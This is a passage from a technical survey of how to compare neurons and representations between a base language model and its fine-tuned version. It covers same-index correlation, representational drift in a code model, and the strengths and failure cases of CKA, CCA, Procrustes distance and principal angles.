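Best matching can find good partners by luck because it searches among many neurons. With 100 inputs and normally distributed activations, the best of 14,336 unrelated neurons (the width of a feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B) would correlate with a given neuron at about 0.4. Same-index correlation involves no search, so it stays near zero for unrelated neurons.

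### Evidence that the neuron axes are not arbitrary

These measures would mean little if a network worked equally well in any rotated coordinate system. The experiments that tested whether networks do used image classifiers, mostly small ones.

In their 2023 study, Brown and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the non-linear function, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. The error rose to about that of a network whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

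So the choice of axes matters, but two training runs don't necessarily produce the same ones. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of ResNet20 classifiers from different random starts. The best-match correlation between the two networks stayed far below 1, and it hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones.

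Khosla and Williams tested whether the axes of separately trained networks align more than chance would predict. They rotated one network's activations in steps towards a random rotation, and at each step recomputed the soft matching correlation with the other network's activations. The correlation was highest with no rotation and fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. The same happened when the two networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or had learned from different datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They suggest that non-linear functions such as ReLU cause this alignment.

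Both findings can be true because Brown and colleagues compared the agreement with a perfect match and with untrained networks, while Khosla and Williams compared it with a random rotation. Together, the results suggest that separately trained networks share their axes to some extent, but far too little to pair up their neurons reliably.

Brown and colleagues obtained a much closer match between networks by freezing two shared blocks, both with a convolutional network and with a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images). Sharing these weights also made it easier to feed the output of one network's early layers into the other's later layers without an adapter, which only works if neurons at the same position have compatible roles.

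### Why a shared starting point justifies matching by position

In two networks with different random initializations, neuron 17 of one has no particular relation to neuron 17 of the other, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. But a fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of its base model, so before training, each active neuron has a correlation of 1 with the base model's neuron at the same index. Training can lower that correlation only by changing the weights.

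For two neurons to swap places during fine-tuning, they would have to swap weights. If their weights are unrelated and have a standard deviation of σ, corresponding weights typically differ by √2σ, so each weight would have to move by about 1.4σ. Fine-tuning can move weights much less than that. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning in post-training, found that no weight moved by as much as 0.01σ, which is less than a hundredth of the change a swap would typically need. This was true whether the run updated all the weights or only a low-rank adapter.

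Supervised fine-tuning can also make only small changes to the weights. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics examples and measured an average change of about 0.00025 per weight. If the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.016 (1/√4,096, a common rule of thumb for a layer with 4,096 inputs), the average change is less than 2% of the standard deviation.

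Small weight changes make swaps very unlikely, but they don't guarantee that each neuron still responds to the same things. An activation is a sum over thousands of inputs, so thousands of tiny changes in a consistent direction can add up. The inputs to a late layer also change when the earlier layers do. Pairing the neurons of a base model and its successor by position is reasonable, but we still have to measure how well each pair agrees. We can check the pairing by finding each neuron's best match in the other model. If that match is nearly always the neuron at the same position, pairing by position has lost little.

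Brown and colleagues mention that this alignment had already allowed researchers to combine several networks fine-tuned from one base model into a single network that was more accurate than any of them.

### Comparisons of base and fine-tuned language models

Few studies have directly compared base and fine-tuned language models neuron by neuron. Those from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare small sets of selected neurons, and they don't establish how strongly the activations of all neurons correlate before and after fine-tuning.

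The broadest comparison uses weights rather than activations. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) took the 458,752 "up" neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B and multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by the matrix that normally turns the model's final activation into token scores. The highest-scoring token serves as a rough label for the neuron. For instance, neuron 1,442 in layer 26 is labelled "dog". After instruction tuning, 75.4% of the neurons, including this one, kept the same label.

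This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. A neuron whose top two tokens are nearly tied can change its label after a tiny change in weights, so some of the remaining 24.6% may work much as before. A neuron can also keep its label but start activating on different inputs, because its activation also depends on the gate weights and earlier layers.

Ji and colleagues compared the neurons that base and instruct models need for almost everything they do. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. A "keystone" neuron is among the most active on prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 of them out of about 1.2 million, and setting them to zero reduced its accuracy on four benchmarks to zero, while setting 90 random neurons to zero had little effect. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 mixture-of-experts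 and Llama 3 families, the keystone neurons of the base and instruct models overlapped strongly. In Gemma 3 the overlap was much lower, although the neurons were distributed similarly across the layers.

Ji and colleagues also repeated the selection with five separate groups of prompts for each model. The sets usually had a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 0.95, and never below 0.73, which shows how much of a difference between models could come from the choice of prompts alone. The Jaccard index also depends on the sizes of the sets. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has only 30 keystone neurons, while the instruct version has 90. Even if all 30 were among the 90, the index would be 0.33. The share of the base model's set that survives, which would be 100%, is the more relevant measure of persistence.

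Two other studies also found that specialised neurons persisted. Du and colleagues looked at *entropy neurons*, which sit in the last feed-forward layer and have large outgoing weights but little effect on the relative scores of tokens. They selected ten such neurons in each model, and most of the ten were the same in the base and post-trained models.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse classifier on neuron activity in fine-tuned models to predict whether an answer was a hallucination, meaning plausible but false. The classifier selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it was right on 78.4% of a set of trivia answers, compared with 61.7% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons also predicted hallucinations in the corresponding base models. They therefore carried the information before instruction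 tuning, although other neurons may have carried it too.

Neurons chosen for a particular task may change more. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) found that the neurons that respond to particular kinds of instruction changed markedly, and new ones appeared after fine-tuning. In models divided into experts (large groups of neurons, only a few of which process each token), the same instructions still activated much the same experts. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) found that the neurons that best distinguish two sets of prompts in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B were mostly in the last tenth of the layers, both before and after instruction tuning. A larger unit can therefore look stable while the neurons inside it change. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that most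 of the attention heads with the strongest effect on sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B were the same before and after instruction tuning.

Studies that look only for the largest changes don't measure how much stayed the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) compared activations at the same positions before and after training a low-rank adapter, and found that the adapter consistently amplified some neurons and suppressed others. Silencing six key neurons together affected the adapted model's performance more than silencing them one at a time. This identifies neurons that matter to the new behaviour, but the other neurons could have kept their roles or changed them slightly.

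These results may mean that broadly important neurons persist and task-specific ones are replaced. But the studies differ in their models, set sizes and rules for choosing neurons, and most of them don't measure the same model twice. An overlap of 20% after fine-tuning would be strong evidence of change if two measurements of the base model overlapped by 90%, but very weak evidence if they overlapped by 25%.

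### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

The most detailed record of changing neurons comes from pretraining. Neuroscientists call it *representational drift* when the neurons that carry a representation change over days and weeks while the animal's behaviour stays stable and the information can still be read from the population as a whole. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for the same phenomenon in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026 about one training run. It does not study fine-tuning, but it is relevant because it tests whether stable behaviour implies stable neurons, with a careful estimate of measurement noise.

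Wilam followed 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len", through 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens. The learning rate was constant throughout. For each construct, one set of prompts used the word in its grammatical role, and another set used the same word elsewhere, for example inside a comment. Wilam scaled each neuron's activations by the neuron's ordinary variation, then subtracted its average on the second set from its average on the first. The 5% of neurons with the largest differences are the construct's *carriers*. OpenCoder has 147,456 feed-forward neurons, so each carrier set contains 7,373.

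To estimate the noise, Wilam generated the prompts twice from the same design and computed the carriers from each version. At a single checkpoint of the trained model, the two sets of carriers shared about 84% of their members. The remaining 16% is the difference to expect when the model has not changed, so Wilam subtracted it from every comparison between checkpoints.

#### Behaviour, reliance and membership

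The behaviour settled early. Sixteen of the constructs have positions where the grammar largely determines the next token, such as the colon after a "for" statement. Wilam tracked the loss at these positions in 24 series. After the first 84 billion tokens (4% of training), the loss was flat in 20 series and rose in the other four.

Meanwhile, the model came to depend more on its current carriers. Wilam removed the carriers of each of the 16 constructs and compared the increase in loss with the increase from removing the same number of random neurons. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training. An extra loss of 0.40 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a third. The evidence is weaker for single constructs. At the end of training, only eight of the 16 had carriers whose removal increased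 the loss more than removing any of 320 random sets did.

The carriers kept changing throughout training for all 169 constructs. Between checkpoints 20,000–30,000 steps apart, 40% of a typical carrier set changed beyond the noise at 84 billion tokens, and 30% still did near the end. Only 14% of the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end of training. Removing that earlier set at the end increased the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons. The 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.42, so Wilam could not distinguish the old carriers from a random set, though they may still have had a small effect. However, a linear probe could read the constructs from the activations with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at all three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it.

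#### Could the study have missed a settled set?

Finding no settled carriers is informative only if the method would have detected them. Wilam therefore added artificial settling, both abrupt and gradual, to the measured series at five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens to test whether the rule detected it. The rule detected no settling in the 338 series without an artificial change. It found more than 99% of the abrupt cases at every point, and more than 99% of the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens. It found none of the gradual cases at 1 trillion tokens or later, because their change was still under way when the record ended, so slow settling late in training remains possible.

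Wilam expected the carriers to settle, and wrote down this hypothesis and a detection rule before examining the data. The original rule found twelve settling dates, all at the same late checkpoint. These were an artefact, because near the end of training the only later checkpoints left to compare were closer together, so less had changed between them. Wilam then corrected the rule, and the test with artificial settling applies to the corrected version.

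#### Neurons that return

Carriers left a construct's set between neighbouring checkpoints about 18 million times, and in 57% of these cases the neuron later returned to the same set. By comparison, 17% of other neurons that were outside the set at the same time later entered it. The median absence lasted 10,000 training steps. In 92.5% of these departures, the neuron's response fell by more than the measurement noise, so most were not just small movements across the 5% threshold.

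However, the whole set did not return to an earlier composition. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the most similar set was always the one at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam describes this as a changing sample from a persisting pool of suitable neurons. If so, a top-k comparison can exaggerate the loss of old carriers, because a neuron missing from the successor's list may still belong to the pool.

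#### What might cause the drift

One proposed cause of this drift is that noise in gradient descent moves the weights along directions that do not change the loss. Wilam reports that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derived such drift for a two-layer network in 2023. Their account predicts faster drift at higher learning rates and slower drift for inputs that occur often.

OpenCoder fits this account only in part. The carriers of common constructs did not change more slowly than those of rare ones. The drift slowed down although the learning rate stayed the same, and the weights in the one layer examined moved less than a free random walk would. Wilam could not test the prediction about learning rates, because the only part of the run with a falling rate also used different data. Wilam considers one explanation best supported, that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and training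 moves among them within a limited region. This fits the returning neurons and the stable readout, but Wilam developed it after seeing the results and presents it as discussion. A better test would train one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

#### How far this applies to fine-tuning

These rates of change can't be applied to an ordinary fine-tuning run. Wilam's closest checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens, apart. If the 10,000 mathematics examples that Ji and colleagues used had 400 tokens each, their whole dataset would contain about as many tokens as OpenCoder processed in a single step. Long post-training runs may come closer to the conditions that Wilam studied, but nobody has shown that they produce the same drift.

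Whether the same neurons persist also depends on how they are selected. Wilam cites a study by Yao and colleagues of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, where a few dozen neurons selected by their contribution to the output largely persisted late in pretraining. A set of 7,373 neurons defined by their responses can keep changing while a small core with a strong effect on the output stays the same. In OpenCoder, however, even the sets containing only the top 1% of neurons never stabilized.

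### What follows if the neurons match, and if they do not

If a neuron's activations on the relevant inputs correlate highly before and after fine-tuning, we can usually reuse its label from the base model. A monitor that uses a single neuron can also keep using the same one, but we need to recheck its threshold because activations can correlate highly even when their scale has changed.

Using the neuron to control behaviour also requires a causal test, which Davies provides for the "dog" neuron. In the base model, forcing the neuron to a high value raised the probability that "dog" follows "My favourite animal is" above 0.9. In the instruct model, doing so turned every answer about favourite animals into a statement about dogs. For this neuron, both the label and the effect survived. The label alone would not have shown that the effect survived, because a network can keep a neuron without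 using it, as the disconnected successor of the small network does with all its neurons.

A match can fail because the neurons changed places, the ranking shifted slightly around a threshold, or the representation rotated within the same plane. In the turned successor, no single neuron equals c any more, but the sum of neurons 1 and 2, divided by √2, still equals c exactly.

Trained networks can also contain well-separated functions that can't be found by dividing up their neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. They took two tasks with no computation in common and looked for two parts of the hidden layer such that removing either part impaired only one task, giving higher scores to cleaner separations. In networks with the tanh activation function, dividing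 the neurons by how much they varied in each task scored 0.00, and a search for a better division reached only 0.08. Rotating the hidden layer first raised the score to 0.37, and a more general invertible linear map raised it to 0.47. Networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, scored 0.59 even without a rotation. These networks were not fine-tuned, but they show that a representation can be intact and separately usable even when no group of neurons corresponds to it.

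## How are representations compared when rotation is allowed?

A fine-tuned model can keep a property of the original model in a rotated form, which a neuron-by-neuron comparison will miss. Comparing the subspaces that the two models' activations occupy tests for subspace persistence. Comparing how the activations for different inputs relate to one another in each model tests for geometric persistence.

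Below, X and Y are the activation matrices of the base model and the successor for the same N inputs, with each column's mean subtracted. As before, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

### Four measures

*Principal angles* describe the tilt between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. To compute them for two k-dimensional subspaces, we put k perpendicular unit vectors that span the first into the columns of a matrix U, and do the same for the second with V. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV. *Projection overlap* is their average square:

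overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k.

Subspace overlap is the share of squared length that a typical vector in one subspace keeps when we project it onto the other. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. We have to choose each subspace first, for instance the one spanned by the k principal components along which the activations vary most.

*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* is the distance that remains after we rotate or reflect one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give its square, which in the present notation is

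min_R ‖X − YR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where R is any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. They first scale X and Y to an overall size of 1, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. The one-to-one matching distance in the previous section has the same form, but allows only reorderings of the neurons.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for one weighted sum of neurons in each model such that the two sums correlate as highly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one model has no dimensions left. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, summarise the correlations ρᵢ by their mean square,

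R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p²) / p = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p,

where the columns of Q_X and Q_Y are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of X and Y, and p is the width of the narrower layer. This looks like projection overlap, but each column of Q has one entry per input instead of one per neuron. CCA therefore compares subspaces of an N-dimensional space of inputs, and the position of a signal among the neurons makes no difference.

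*Linear CKA*, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA uses a table for each model that contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables, each read as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if the tables are the same up to an overall scale.

The measures ignore different changes to the activations:

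| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rotating the whole space | Scaling everything | Any invertible linear map | Adding a constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal angles and overlap | no | no | yes | only within the subspace | yes |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | yes, if we scale first | no | yes |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Singular vector CCA, a variant of CCA, first discards the smaller principal components, so a linear map can change the score by changing which components are large. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), another variant, gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations. It computes these weights neuron by neuron, and Kornblith and colleagues list it as sensitive to both invertible linear maps and rotations.

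### Location and geometry

Suppose fine-tuning moves c in the small network from neuron 1 to neuron 3, so the activation changes from (c, n, 0, 0) to (0, n, c, 0). The base model's activations lie in the plane of neurons 1 and 2, and the successor's lie in the plane of neurons 2 and 3. Both planes contain the direction of neuron 2, so the first principal angle is 0 degrees. The remaining directions, those of neurons 1 and 3, are perpendicular, so the second angle is 90 degrees. The overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

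The dot product between two inputs' activations is c₁c₂ + n₁n₂ both before and after the move. CKA is therefore exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, even though a frozen probe on neuron 1 no longer receives any signal. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about the layers of a single network, where a high CKA shows that two layers preserve similar geometry but not that one copies the other.

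CKA can also stay high when a property disappears. Let the base activation be (0.2c, n), leaving out the idle neurons. A readout of (5, 0) recovers c exactly. If fine-tuning changes the activation to (0, n), no readout can recover c. But over the four inputs, XᵀX has the diagonal entries 0.16 and 4, while XᵀY and YᵀY both have 0 and 4, so

CKA = 16 / (√(0.16² + 4²) × 4) = 1/√1.0016 ≈ 0.999.

Ding and colleagues explain why weak signals have so little effect on CKA. If two representations have the same principal directions and differ only in their singular values, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between those values. CKA depends on products of the squared values, so the largest values dominate. In this example, c accounts for 3.8% of the variance but contributes only 0.0016 of the 1.0016 under the square root.

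The following table compares this loss with changes that lose nothing. The base activation is (c, n, 0, 0) in every row but the last. The overlap and CCA scores are averages over the base model's two dimensions.

| Change | Overlap | R²_CCA | Procrustes distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned: ((c+n)/√2, (c−n)/√2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c moved: (0, n, c, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both moved: (0, 0, c, n) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
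| Stretched: (3c, n, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| n mixed in: (c+5n, n, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| c erased: (0.2c, n) to (0, n) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.999 |

CKA is 0.71 when 5n is mixed into neuron 1, even though the readout (1, −5, 0, 0) still recovers c perfectly. It is 0.999 when c is erased. Procrustes distance also ranks the erasure as the smaller change. CCA ranks the two changes correctly here, but only because we divided by the base model's two dimensions. After the erasure, the successor varies in only one dimension, and dividing by one would have given the erasure a perfect score.

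Kornblith and colleagues gave more weight to the large principal components because they found that networks trained from different random starts have similar large components, and distances between inputs depend mostly on these. A measure that ignores the scale of each direction scores networks that match only in their large components the same as networks that match only in their small ones. These reasons justify using CKA to summarize a whole layer, but not to check one weak property.

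The difference matters in *unlearning*, where a developer tries to remove something a model has learned. *POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning in representations, justifies using CKA on the grounds that the score is stable under rotation, uniform scaling and mild stretching. But CKA is symmetric, so the erasure example also works in reverse. If a model that never learned c has the activation (0, n), and an "unlearned" model still has (0.2c, n), their CKA is 0.999 even though c remains fully readable in the "unlearned" model.

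### Scores to expect by chance

Two random planes in a four-dimensional space overlap by 0.5 on average, so the overlap of 0.5 in the example with c moved to neuron 3 is no higher than what is expected by chance. A random unit vector in d dimensions has an average squared length of 1/d along any given direction, so its projection onto a k-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of k/d. This holds for each of the k basis vectors of a random subspace, so the expected overlap is also k/d. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.012 for subspaces of 50 dimensions and 0.25 for subspaces of 1,024. An overlap of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of persistence for the 50-dimensional subspaces but very weak evidence for the 1,024-dimensional ones.

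The cosine similarity between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. However, this baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, whereas activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. The *participation ratio* estimates how many dimensions they effectively use:

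D_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. Two independent vectors with these variances have cosines with a spread of about 1/√D_eff. If D_eff is 100, a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable however many neurons the layer has. A fairer baseline for fine-tuned models therefore draws random directions with the same variances as the activations.

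For CCA, the chance score depends on the number of inputs, N. Centring removes one dimension from the space of inputs, so two unrelated layers with p neurons each have an expected R²_CCA of p/(N − 1), which is 0.5 for 500 neurons and 1,001 inputs. With as many neurons as inputs, the score is normally 1 whatever the activations are. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure that ignores all invertible linear maps has the same problem.

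CKA doesn't fail so completely, but small samples inflate it too. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for unrelated random matrices with P₁ and P₂ columns:

CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N+1)P₁)(P₂² + (N+1)P₂)).

For two layers of equal width P, this simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). With 4,096 neurons each, unrelated layers score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs, 0.29 on 10,000 and 0.04 on 100,000. The diagonal of each model's table contains the dot product of each activation with itself, which is always positive. With many neurons and few inputs, these entries dominate both tables and make them similar. If the neurons are correlated, the participation ratio replaces P, so scores are less inflated for layers that effectively use few dimensions.

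A debiased version of CKA removes the diagonal's contribution and can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and columns with unrelated random matrices of up to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity. They then compared image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA showed no alignment before or after shuffling. For functional MRI, debiased CKA showed a small positive alignment, which disappeared after shuffling.

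#### A few large coordinates

A single large coordinate can also dominate raw cosine similarity, and using more inputs does not fix this. Suppose two activations have 4,096 coordinates each. One coordinate is 100 in both activations, while the others are unrelated, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The dot product is about 10,000 and each squared length is about 14,095, so the cosine is about 0.71 even though 4,095 of the coordinates are unrelated. Conversely, if those 4,095 coordinates are identical but the large one changes sign, the cosine is about −0.42.

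Subtracting the mean solves the problem if the large coordinate has the same value for every input. If it varies, it can still dominate cosines and the dot products in CKA. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all coordinates equal weight, but also magnifies noise in coordinates that barely vary. Recomputing the score without the few largest coordinates shows how much they affect it.

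### Early tests against behaviour

By 2021, researchers were drawing different conclusions about the same networks depending on whether they used CCA or CKA. Ding and colleagues proposed judging the measures by two standards. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity).

To test specificity, they compared BERT models pretrained from different random starts. By PWCCA, the two models' seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the score showed a larger difference than a new random start would cause. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing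 would give 50%. Procrustes distance passed the same threshold after they deleted about 85% of the components, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, with the probe at 75%. The erasure in the small network is an extreme case of the information loss that CKA missed here.

Ding and colleagues also measured whether larger distances between representations corresponded to larger differences in behaviour. The table gives some of their rank correlations, where 1 means that the distances and the behavioural differences are in the same order.

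| What varied | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Accuracy of a sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

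The second row is the most relevant to fine-tuning. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from the same BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked this variation in accuracy, although the activations came only from ordinary examples. In the last row, none of the measures was much use. These tests compare fine-tuned models with one another, so they don't show how well the scores track changes from a base model to its fine-tuned version.

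Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also change dramatically when little else does. Suppose a share ρ of the inputs, at most half, keeps its activations, while all the other activations move a distance t in the same direction. As t grows, the CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √D_eff,

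where m is the mean activation of the inputs that stayed in place and s is the average squared length of all the original activations. In the small network, we can move the two inputs with c = −1 further and further from the two with c = +1. Then ρ = 1/2, ‖m‖² = 1, s = 2 and D_eff = 2, so CKA falls towards 0.71, even though c becomes easier to read.

The formula also explains the effect of a single outlier. After centring, moving one activation away from the rest is the same as moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/N. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001.

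Davari and colleagues confirmed this in an image classifier. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images and shifted those of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA soon fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy. Shifting a single image's activations had a similar effect, but only over a much larger distance.

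They then trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% after they maximised the similarity between all pairs of layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. They could also make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of accuracy. In the last hidden layer of the network with maximised scores, training had moved part of one class far away from the other images, much as the theorem would suggest.

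These manipulations are possible, but ordinary fine-tuning does not deliberately optimise CKA. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes may not occur in many applications. Their warning applies most strongly to models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as those downloaded from the internet. They recommend using several measures, including simple ones such as Procrustes distance.

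### Newer benchmarks and measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks for text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in models' accuracy or individual predictions. The other four check whether the scores can distinguish models trained on different labels, on different shortcuts in the data or with different amounts of data augmentation, and whether nearby layers score as more similar than distant ones.

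No measure did best on every test. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Even in language models, it can miss important changes. On BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.48 with differences in individual predictions, but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. It scored 0.38 at separating BERT models by the shortcuts they had learned, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Jaccard similarity, which here compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, scored 0.64.

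The ReSi results also show how much preprocessing matters. The benchmark contains two versions of Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether the activations are first scaled to the same overall size. The version with scaling scored 0.49 at separating BERT models trained on true labels from those trained on randomised ones, while the version without it scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations evidently carried information about training, which the scaling removed. All these tests use the final hidden layer, so the rankings could differ for middle layers.

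CKA can also disagree with more direct tests of function, such as a score based on whether one network's later layers can use another's activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that the two scores can differ considerably, at least on inputs chosen to have nearly the same activations as ordinary images in the first network.

#### How geometry is distributed over neurons

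Two 2026 papers measure properties that rotation-invariant scores leave out. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) tests whether different halves of a layer's neurons contain the same geometry. The method splits the neurons at random, calculates the cosine distances between all pairs of inputs within each half, and correlates the two rankings of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits.

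A variant of the small network shows how this depends on the neurons. The activation (c, n, c, n)/√2 has the same dot products as (c, n, 0, 0), so the CKA between them is 1. Of the three ways to split four neurons into pairs, two put one copy of c and one copy of n in each half of (c, n, c, n)/√2, so the distances agree. No split of (c, n, 0, 0) does this. Raju found the same effect in a larger representation. Rotating it to its principal components left CKA at 1.000 but lowered the stability score from 0.903 to nearly 0.

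This score describes one model at a time, so a high value before and after fine-tuning would not show that the model kept the same geometry. But a fall in the score could mean that a monitor reading only some of the neurons has become less reliable. Raju tested pretrained image models and found that, on five of six datasets, higher stability was associated with more consistent results from probes on random subsets of features, after accounting for how well the representation suited the task.

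*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) measures movement during training with the *Bures distance* between covariance matrices, which describe how activations vary and which neurons vary together. The matrices stay in the original neuron coordinates, so the distance depends on location. When c moves from neuron 1 to neuron 3 in the small network, the Bures distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to √2. But the covariance matrix does not record which input produced which activation, so swapping c and n leaves it unchanged and the distance is 0.

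Krishnagopal also divided the total distance that a representation travels during training by the distance between its start and end points. In small networks, after accounting for task complexity, this ratio predicted how much the representation would change with further training, while the distance between the start and end points did not. If the same holds for fine-tuned models, a small difference between a base model and its successor does not show that the representation will stay stable in the next round of training.

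### Choosing the allowed transformations in advance

Allowing more transformations makes persistence easier to find, because a larger set never worsens the best match. When the successor's activation is (c+5n, n, 0, 0), its smallest distance from the base model is 0.80 if we can only reorder neurons, 0.73 if we can rotate the activations, and 0 if we can apply any invertible linear map. Someone who tried all three and reported only the last could claim that the representation had survived completely, even though the sign of neuron 1 now gives n instead of c.

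This is a good objection to choosing the set after seeing the scores, but not to large sets in general. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues recommend first deciding which representations count as equivalent, then choosing a measure that ignores exactly the corresponding transformations. Their example is word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these representations would destroy the meaning of the axes, so a rotated version should not count as equivalent.

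For fine-tuning, we can base this decision on what the representation still has to support:

| What has to keep working | Changes it can tolerate | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The label of a single neuron | Rescaling that neuron | Same-index correlation |
| A frozen probe | Only changes that leave its answers the same | The probe itself, or angles in the original coordinates |
| A new nearest-neighbour search | Rotation and uniform scaling | Procrustes distance or CKA |
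| A newly fitted linear probe | Any invertible linear map | CCA, with many more inputs than neurons |

The network's own later layers are harder to place in this table because fine-tuning changes them too. Finding out which changes they tolerate requires testing the network's outputs.

If the comparison has no particular purpose, it is reasonable to start without aligning the representations. Kornblith and colleagues developed CKA for networks that may have different random initializations. A base model and its fine-tuned version share a starting point, so a rotation between them is itself a finding, and a measure that ignores rotation would hide it.

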